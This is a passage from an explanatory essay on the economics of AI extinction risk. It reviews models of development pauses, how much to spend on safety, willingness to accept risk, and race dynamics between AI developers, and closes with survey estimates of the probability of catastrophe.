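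The ceiling on danger is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without protection, the danger from the final AI would be 57 times that ceiling, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

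Gan's learn-first policy comes fairly close to this limit. The company does only safety research for a year before starting the full-speed development path. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, the path takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research. This policy satisfies both promises as long as research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is the 8% given earlier, and at the assumed productivity it is 2%.

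Under the full learn-first policy, customers receive nothing until month 30. They lose all of the first two years' value but only 13% of the value over five years, because AI services become far more valuable towards the end. If the regulator could be sure of the assumed productivity, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value. This shorter policy leaves an 8% risk because it has no margin for error. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the five-year loss under the full policy rises from 13% to 43%.

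These results depend less on the 75% starting risk than on the assumed productivity of safety research. Gan also tries starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the productivity needed to keep both promises stays the same. But he lowers the ceiling in proportion each time, so a company with a less dangerous AI has to meet a stricter limit. At the assumed productivity, a year of research with all computing power on safety removes about 94% of later risk, which is between the two fastest rates Bostrom considers, 90% and 99%.

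Bostrom would hurry towards AGI and pause once it exists, because in his timing models an AGI that nobody has launched can't cause the catastrophe, so researchers can study it safely. Gan's policy pauses near the beginning, because in Gan's model a powerful AI is dangerous as soon as it exists. If development runs at full speed, three-quarters of the risk comes in the last three months. Pausing for safety research after about month 16 therefore raises the total risk.

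Gan also tests a case that favours a later pause, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. The best start for a 12-month pause then moves to month nine. Pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 27%, while pausing at the start lowers it to 30%, so timing makes little difference even in this case.

A strict ceiling can be counterproductive when safety research is weak. If the research is a quarter as productive as assumed, Gan's ceiling delays development by up to 52 months and raises the total risk by 20 percentage points when he holds the full-speed risk at 75%, because a small monthly risk adds up over that time. In the same case, reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research lowers the risk by 15 points and keeps the delay to a year. But if safety research achieves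 nothing, those fixed shares raise the risk by five points because they only slow the company down.

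## How much should be spent to lower the risk?

A planner who can't stop AGI may still be able to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that advanced AI will arrive and asks what share of national income should go towards lowering the danger. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per head, about $85,000. Jones estimates that if the danger will arrive within two decades, spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well it works.

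Jones also uses Covid-19 as a comparison, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by cutting economic activity. At today's incomes, that is $3,400 a person. If it prevented one death per 1,000 people, each life saved cost $3.4 million, well below the official value of a life. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and he warns against relying on the analogy.

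Neither calculation allows for how much safety the money would buy, so Jones builds a model that does.

### A budget with diminishing returns

In the model, people spend a share s of their income on safety every year until the danger arrives, and consume the rest. If they survive, they enjoy the remainder of their lives. They should keep raising s until the last dollar's worth of consumption they give up equals the value of the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones writes this condition as

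s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the extinction risk and V is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Consumption is about $56,000 per person, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an elasticity of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

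For the full calculation, Jones supposes that the danger is ten years away and that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The risk is then

δ(s) = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10s)

Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years, one year's GDP in total, therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Someone who is 40 now will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives, which cuts the value of their life from 180 years' consumption to 135. Discounting at 1% a year reduces it to 122. With γ = 2, Jones's condition becomes

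(1 − s)^(−2) = 4.23 × (1/2)^(10s)

The left side is the value of the last dollar of consumption, which rises as people give up more. The right side is the value of the safety that dollar would buy, where 4.23 is 10 × log 2 × 0.5% × 122. The two are equal when s is 15.8%, which leaves an extinction risk of 0.67%.

Jones then changes one assumption at a time. The best share falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%. It rises to 23.2% if the risk starts at 2%. These results count only people alive today. If Jones adds a future population as large as today's, with lives worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

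Since nobody knows the right inputs, he also runs ten million simulations with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranges from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending can remove from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The effectiveness of spending and the time until the danger arrives also vary. On average, the best amount to spend is 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of cases it is at least 1%. In 33% of cases it is best to spend nothing, because the risk is so small, or spending reduces it so little, that the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. If the starting risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP.

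### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

These percentages are too high. The right side of Jones's condition has a factor of 10 because people spend on safety for ten years. But they also give up consumption in each of those years, and the left side counts the loss only once.

The mistake is clear in dollars, because the spending costs more than the lower risk is worth. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' consumption, or about $88,000. It lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The Jones slides of August 2025 have the same problem. They describe the baseline as spending a year's GDP to lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which costs $85,000 a person for a reduction worth $25,000.

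Counting all ten years of lost consumption lowers the figure from 4.23 to 0.42. The first dollar then buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. The table applies this correction to other levels of risk and keeps Jones's other baseline assumptions. Jones reports the first two figures in the second column, and the rest follow from his formulas.

| Extinction risk over the decade | Best share of GDP, as Jones calculates it | With all ten years' cost | With all ten years' cost and one future generation |
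|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% | 29.5% |

With the correction, if only existing people count, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk over the decade reaches about 2.4%. Below that, the decision depends on whether future generations matter, a question Jones had hoped to avoid. In the corrected simulations, some spending is worthwhile in only about 15% of cases when the starting risk is up to 2%, compared with 67% in his results. When the starting risk is up to 10%, it is worthwhile in about half.

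The rough calculation needs the same correction, which reduces 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, still about $56 billion a year for the United States. It doesn't fall to zero because its constant elasticity makes the first dollars extremely effective, whereas in the full model they have little effect. Halving the removable risk in that model takes a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, and the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the last. Real safety spending would presumably go first to the cheapest and most promising measures, so the full model's corrected answer of zero is no better a guide to policy than the original 15.8%. Jones's first calculation, the $100,000 a person, is unaffected because it measures the value of removing a 1% risk completely, regardless of what that would cost.

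### The price of a guarantee

Growiec and Prettner calculate willingness to pay instead of a budget. This is the share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to have a guaranteed cornucopia rather than a risky AGI. They use log utility (γ = 1), which makes the share easy to derive.

If consumption starts at C₀ and grows at rate g, total welfare in cornucopia is

W = (log C₀ + g/ρ) / ρ

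where ρ is the discount rate. An immediate extinction risk of p destroys pW of this on average. Now suppose people avoid the risk but keep only a share k of their consumption. With log utility, this lowers flow utility by −log k every year, however rich they are, which adds up to −log k / ρ. They are indifferent when the two losses are equal:

k = exp[−p × (log C₀ + g/ρ)]

With growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and the starting consumption in their tables (log C₀ = 10.76), a 10% risk gives

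k = exp[−0.1 × (10.76 + 10)] = exp(−2.076) ≈ 0.125

The formula implies that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and 19% to remove a 1% risk. Using Jones's value of a life-year changes the 10.76 in the formula to 6, and people would still give up 80% to remove the 10% risk.

Sacrificing 87.5% of consumption in cornucopia amounts to a delay, because consumption grows so fast. At 30% growth, people who keep an eighth of their consumption are always about seven years behind where they would have been. Most of the payments also come from people far richer than anyone today.

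Growiec and Prettner also apply the method to later dangers, and estimate that people would pay 92% of consumption to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. People would pay 25% to avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of an AI that can't be corrected and causes extinction after 50 years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal".

Willingness to pay is the most that complete safety could be worth, but no one can buy a guarantee that AGI will bring unlimited prosperity. The budget therefore also depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk. People should stop spending when the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, even if much of the risk remains.

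A result from computer security shows how large the difference can be. Gordon and Loeb found in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best budget for protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Jones's formula for risk has the same property if a dollar of consumption keeps the same value throughout. Let D be the value of removing all the removable risk, and let z be the value of the safety that the first dollar buys. The best total budget is

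D × (log z) / z

if z is above 1, and zero otherwise. The fraction is largest when z is about 2.7, where it equals 37%. When safety is very expensive, it isn't worth buying, and when it is very cheap, people soon have nearly all they can get.

In Jones's baseline, D is 0.5% × 122, or 61% of a year's income. The best budget is therefore at most 22% of a year's income, or 2.2% a year for ten years, however effective the spending is. If $100 billion were enough to halve the removable risk, z would be about 130 and the best budget would be roughly $70 billion a year, or 0.2% of American GDP. That spending would remove 99% of the removable risk.

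### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A common longtermist argument for spending heavily on safety is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a government that fully accepted this argument would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more than governments do.

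In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at about 1.85% over a decade. They estimate that a package of measures, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, with up to $10 billion of that for AI.

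Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. A catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the population, so the package saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
2. At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If all the costs come now and all the benefits in ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

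The package passes a cost-benefit test even under these pessimistic assumptions, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost, with each life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate.

The weak part of the argument is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains the estimate but provides little evidence for it. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.0045 percentage points. The two papers value lives similarly, but Shulman and Thornley assume that early spending is more than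 20 times as effective as Jones assumes.

Shulman and Thornley also expect steeply diminishing returns, partly because safety measures overlap. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading widely, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1%. If safer laboratories halved the first chance, the total risk would fall by half a percentage point. A warning system that halved the second chance would achieve the same reduction on its own, but only a quarter of a point if the laboratories were already safer. They conclude that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the safety that a longtermist government would.

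Longtermism has a small role in their scheme. Citizens may be willing to pay for things that mainly help future generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, and governments can take that willingness into account. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would support spending $1.65 billion a year.

Andrew Leigh's lecture at the University of Tasmania shows how a minister uses this work. He cites Jones for the claim that spending 1% of GDP is justified even with no weight on future generations, and gives a baseline figure of above 8%. That figure is the average of Jones's simulations, so it includes the missing years of cost. Leigh doesn't propose a budget, but he wants governments to ask how each new technology affects the yearly risk of extinction, as they already ask how it affects jobs and growth. He recommends that a country of Australia's size excel in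 one area, such as cyber security or the evaluation of AI systems, instead of attempting everything. He also argues that governments neglect prevention, even when it is good value, because ministers get little credit for disasters that never happen.

### What the world spends now

Charitable spending on AI safety is growing fast from a low base. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of $9 million in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. The sum also counts some money twice, when one fund gives to another.

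It leaves out most government spending and the safety work that AI companies fund themselves. Government programmes can be small. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute leads a £27 million international fund for alignment research, with part of the money coming from companies and charities. Company spending is harder to estimate. The *Overview* put it at roughly $32 million a year for four leading developers in 2023, when they were much smaller.

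The charitable total of $1.85 billion equals about 0.006% of American GDP. In an interview with the Stanford business school, Jones says the right amount is at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times as much (Gilson 2026). His slides also give a lower figure of $100 billion, which he calls straightforward to justify and which is more than 50 times the charitable total.

### Can money buy safety?

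The main objection to much larger budgets is that safety research may lack people rather than money. A field with a few thousand suitable people could not spend $310 billion well next year. The *Overview* describes an argument by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that talent is scarcer than funding, because donors can give money quickly but researchers take years to train. Experienced people who could lead teams are scarcer still. Coefficient Giving is now looking for founders to start new organisations, because there are important safety problems "that no one owns".

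One reply is that money can relieve these shortages over time by paying for training and attracting researchers to the field. Besides funding research, Jones suggests slowing AI down or concentrating on narrower systems, such as AI for medicine. The cost of these measures is lost output, as most of the cost was during Covid. A shortage of researchers doesn't limit them, but competition does. Jones told Gilson that each company has reason to keep racing if it expects the others to continue. He has also suggested a tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

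Another reply is that even a small reduction in risk would justify the spending. The table shows how much a given sum would have to lower the extinction risk to pay for itself, counting only the lives of 330 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, and ignoring discounting.

| Total spending | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| $1.85 billion | 1 in 1.8 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 330,000 |
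| $100 billion | 1 in 33,000 |
| $310 billion | 1 in 11,000 |

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $100 billion would lower the risk by about one in 90,000, which isn't enough to justify the spending. Under Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, the reduction would easily be large enough. If lives in other countries were counted, a smaller reduction would justify the spending in every case, since Americans are about 4% of the world's population.

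*Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* questions a different assumption in work like Jones's, that misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A planner who shares this doubt can lower the starting risk to account for it. If such an AI has only a one-in-five chance of being harmful, a 5% risk becomes 1%, and the corrected model's best budget falls from 8.3% of GDP to zero.

The break-even figures apply to each additional sum as well as to the total. If the first $10 billion hires the best available researchers and pays for the most useful tests, it could easily meet the break-even figure while the next $90 billion falls short. The figures therefore support expanding safety budgets well beyond $1.85 billion as long as good projects remain, but they can't show that there are enough good projects to spend 1% of GDP on. That depends on how productive safety research is, which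 nobody has measured, as Gan notes in his work on pauses.

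## Whose willingness to take the risk should count?

The social planner in these models acts for one typical person, usually an American with average consumption. Real people differ in income, age and attitude to risk, so they would accept different maximum risks of extinction for the same benefits. A few companies and governments make the decision, rather than everyone together, and they have reasons to accept more risk than the planner would.

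### Rich and poor, old and young

With γ = 2, the value of a life-year in Jones's model is

v(c) = 7c − 1

where c is consumption as a multiple of the American average. Someone at the average values a year of life at six years' consumption, and someone with half as much to spend values it at only 2.5. Suppose an AI adds 10% a year to consumption and carries a 2% yearly risk of extinction, so that g/δ is 5. The average person never turns it on, because 6 is more than 5. The poorer person runs it for 5.4 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 10%.

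Jones reports the general pattern and the figures for the average person. The other figures in the table follow from his formulas.

| Consumption (US average = 1) | Value of a life-year, in years of that person's consumption | Yearly risk above which the person never starts the AI | Highest one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4% | 10% |
| 1 | 6 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
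| 2 | 13 | 0.8% | 2.4% |

With log utility, income matters much less. The three life-year values are then 5.3, 6 and 6.7, and all three people would refuse the AI with the 2% yearly risk. The formula can't show what risk the world's poorest people would accept, because with γ = 2 it counts their lives as worse than death.

The table assumes that everyone's consumption grows equally fast. In a society of two people, one with half the average consumption and one with twice the average, a planner who adds up their welfare accepts a one-time risk of up to 6.1% if AI raises growth to 10% for both. If only the richer person gets the faster growth, the cut-off falls to 1.3%, because the poorer person bears the risk without gaining anything. So poor people's greater willingness to take the risk supports building AGI only if they can expect to share the gains.

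Age and health have a similar effect. In Jones's formula for a singularity, a higher death rate raises the cut-off. People who will probably die within ten years won't see much ordinary growth, so they gain more from getting rich immediately. They also have fewer years to lose. The difference is larger still if AGI might cure them, as in Bostrom's examples of people with 10 and 60 years left. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for safer AI and still expect to benefit from it. These calculations don't include an old person's willingness to make sacrifices for a grandchild.

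People can usually act on such differences, as when one person takes a dangerous job for the higher pay and another turns it down. Nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction, so the choice needs some rule for combining people's preferences. For the three people in the table, majority voting gives a cut-off of 4.9%, adding up their welfare gives 5.7%, and letting anyone veto the gamble gives 2.4%. In their models, economists generally add up welfare, but this is a moral choice that they assume without defending.

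### Is a shared risk worse than separate ones?

Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary reason why many people disagree. The economists Robson and Samuelson argued in 2010 that evolution should make creatures more averse to a risk they all share than to an equal risk that each faces separately.

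Suppose, for example, that there are two large animal populations in which each survivor leaves two offspring. In one, each animal has a separate 10% chance of dying before it breeds, while in the other there is a 10% chance each generation that every animal dies before breeding. Each animal faces the same danger, and both populations grow by 80% a generation on average. But after 50 generations, the population with separate risks is almost certainly thriving, while the one with the shared risk has a 99.5% chance of being extinct. Most of the animals alive by then will descend from ancestors that avoided shared dangers.

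Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk death, because children partly make up for a person's own death but not for everyone's. They suggest that any extra aversion to extinction can be added to the discount rate, which they already vary. This doesn't work for an immediate risk, because with γ = 1.5 a higher discount rate makes their planner accept more risk, when extra aversion should make the planner accept less.

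A simpler approach is to count extinction as k times as bad as losing the same lives separately. For Jones's one-time gamble with γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cut-off for acceptable risk then falls from 4.9% to 2.5% if k is 2, and to 0.5% if k is 10.

An evolutionary explanation for a feeling doesn't show that the feeling is right. A stronger argument concerns Jones's arithmetic, which assumes that losing 10% of the population makes every later generation 10% smaller too. If the survivors rebuilt the population within a century or two, most of that loss would never happen, whereas extinction is permanent. Anyone who values future people should therefore consider the shared risk worse.

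Extinction risk can also change how much people care about the future. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the prospect of extinction always makes people more impatient, while having children can offset at least part of the impatience caused by their own mortality. Impatient people place less value on preventing a distant disaster, so expecting extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it.

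### Why developers may accept more

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion today, would be worth $3 trillion if its AGI succeeded, and would be worth nothing after a catastrophe. If it maximizes only expected profit, it would accept a risk of catastrophe up to a cut-off of 1 − 1/3, or 67%. The cut-off is this high because the company values its second trillion as much as its first and ignores the deaths of everyone else. The people who run it would die too, so they have a personal reason to accept less risk.

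The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the general problem as a market failure. Companies have little incentive to prevent harms that are spread widely, arrive late or are hard to trace. Extra testing also delays a product, so a company can lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. They see their results for γ of 1 or below as partly representing this case. With a life-year worth six years' consumption, lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 in their baseline raises the cut-off from 16% to 59%, so decision-makers who were bolder than the public could accept a much higher risk.

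But leaders can keep developing AGI without being reckless. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce their model of AI competition in *Racing to Ruin*.

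### How a race lowers safety

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first. Its AGI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

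A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AGI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AGI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

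s = µ / (en)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If two teams with µ and e both equal to 1 choose a safety level of 0.9, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 gains 0.009 and loses 0.005, so both keep cutting. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team still has an even chance of winning. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

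The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can see when a gamble would help. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. The model makes competition look especially harmful because it assumes that any team willing to fall behind could make its AGI completely safe. If AGI is dangerous even when developed carefully, ending the race removes only part of the risk.

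Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, an unfinished student draft, puts this kind of race into Jones's running-time model. The AI adds 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the leader is ahead by the equivalent of 1.8 years of running the AI, and the loser ends up with 30% less consumption than the winner. The leader has to run the AI for long enough that the follower no longer wants to overtake. With log utility, Currie finds that this takes 139 years and leaves a 25% chance of survival, whereas Jones's planner stops after 40 years with a 67% chance. (The draft prints these as 0.25% and 0.67%.)

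Currie's equation leaves out the extra growth that the follower would get by running the AI for longer than the leader. Including it makes the race worse, leaving a 9% chance of survival. More cautious preferences reduce the damage but don't prevent it. With γ = 2, the corrected equation gives a race of 16 years and a 15% risk of extinction, compared with 4.5 years and 4% for the planner. With either set of preferences, even the winner would have been better off if nobody had used the AI.

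### What the 2026 models change

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Firms may race even when they expect AGI to harm them. In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda points out that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race.

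Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster in which two firms each lose 10, and that otherwise the winner of the race gains 8. If one firm races alone, the other expects to lose 5. By joining in, the second firm gets an even chance of winning and cuts its expected loss to 3. Both would prefer that nobody raced, because then they would lose nothing. Neither would race alone, since even a certain winner expects to lose 1, so each races only because it expects the other to. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation while it continues to race. According to the Harris School article, a firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too.

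In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose once, without seeing what the others do. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can watch each other and stop at any time, but can't restart. Development raises profits, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. In one example, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30%, and taking business from an equally advanced rival raises them at a further 50%. The hazard rate starts at 20% and grows. If development didn't take business from rivals, firms would stop when the hazard rate reached 30%, after running a 22% total risk of disaster. Two equally advanced competitors may continue until it reaches 80%, after running a 78% total risk.

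They go no further than that if each sees immediately when the other stops. If they find out too slowly, Fudenberg and Koh find that both may race until disaster is certain, because a firm would fall behind after stopping before its rival responded. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster when each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a type that never stops.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models concern different information. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but learning that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. Inspectors who could verify a pause without revealing technical progress might therefore provide most of the benefit with less of the danger.

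In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh also let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low compared with the profits from speed, only racing is stable. If it is high, the firms keep pace with safety without government involvement. In between, either outcome is possible, and hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

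"Low" here means low for firms that count only their own lost profits. With one set of parameter values in the paper, restraint can't last unless the effective hazard is at least 50% per unit of time, which any planner in this literature would consider enormous. Self-interest alone may therefore restrain firms only when the danger is already far above what the public would accept.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition adds to the risk of catastrophe. In the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, three companies race at full speed and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule bound all three and served only their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

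A company racing the others accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, 0.25 points is enough. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5 points of the difference, and another 0.5 comes from each company bearing only a third of the harm from its own speed. This split depends heavily on the assumed strength of the contest, which Gan sets so that companies choose the speed in the scenario. The two factors also amplify each other. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, and making each company count all the harm it causes lowers it to 33%.

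On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, companies that have to do more safety research respond by racing faster. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every company's computing power lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. If the companies also coordinated their speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

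### The case for competing

In Gan's scenario, racing brings the benefits of AGI 51 months sooner. About 3% of the world's population would die in that time at today's rate. If AGI could have saved them, that is a large loss, but it is small compared with a 69-percentage-point rise in the chance of catastrophe. If racing raised the risk by only one or two points, a planner who counted only existing people might prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who fear that government limits on AI would mainly protect the profits of established companies.

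A more common argument is that if careful developers stop, careless ones will build AGI first. Suppose a careful developer's AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and its rival's has a 40% chance. If the careful developer races, the rival has a 20% chance of winning, and the overall risk is 16%. If it pauses, the risk from its own AGI falls to 5%, but the rival's chance of winning rises to 60% and the overall risk to 26%. With these numbers, the pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival's chance of winning stays below about 31%.

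The argument is valid, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", which arises when competitors differ in how risky their AI would be. If each developer in the example thinks it is the careful one, both will race, and at least one is wrong.

Governments face the same temptation. RAND modelled a race in which countries choose whether to accelerate AI development, and expects their incentives to keep favouring acceleration. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

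Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in a country's own interest either, because it adds other dangers, such as nuclear instability, makes safety research less likely to succeed, and may not give the winner complete dominance. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits at much lower risk. Judging by the models of hidden progress, their case depends on whether countries can verify each other's restraint.

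### What the public thinks

Polls give some indirect evidence on whether Americans would give the consent that Häggström demands. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post whose author used an AI agent to find the figures, cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday.

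These answers show widespread worry, but not the highest risk people would accept. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want to stop it for good or only to wait until it is safer. The risk that Jones's planner accepts also depends heavily on whether waiting is possible and whether AI lengthens lives. A survey of acceptable risk would therefore have to tell people what they stand to gain, who would share the gains, and whether they could still have them later.

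## How well are the inputs known?

Economists choose most of the numbers that go into these models. Some of these numbers, such as the extra pay people accept for dangerous work, have decades of evidence behind them, but the probability of extinction is based on opinion.

### The chance of extinction

The largest body of expert opinion comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Jones's planner with γ = 2 accepts a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for growth of 10% a year, so the decision is close if the risk is at the survey's median, but the planner would reject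 AGI if the risk is at the mean.

As Jones notes, the median was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. The 10% came from a narrower question, about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one that includes it, so the group's answers are inconsistent. The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median answer to nearly the same question was about 50%, though people who attend such an event may already be worried.

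Superforecasters, who are forecasters with good track records, gave much lower numbers in a 2022 tournament, with a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Growiec and Prettner found that forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Metaculus users have an incentive to underestimate this risk, because they couldn't collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

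Newer estimates attach different conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects recent statements by AI researchers, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

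| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | About 3% |
| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
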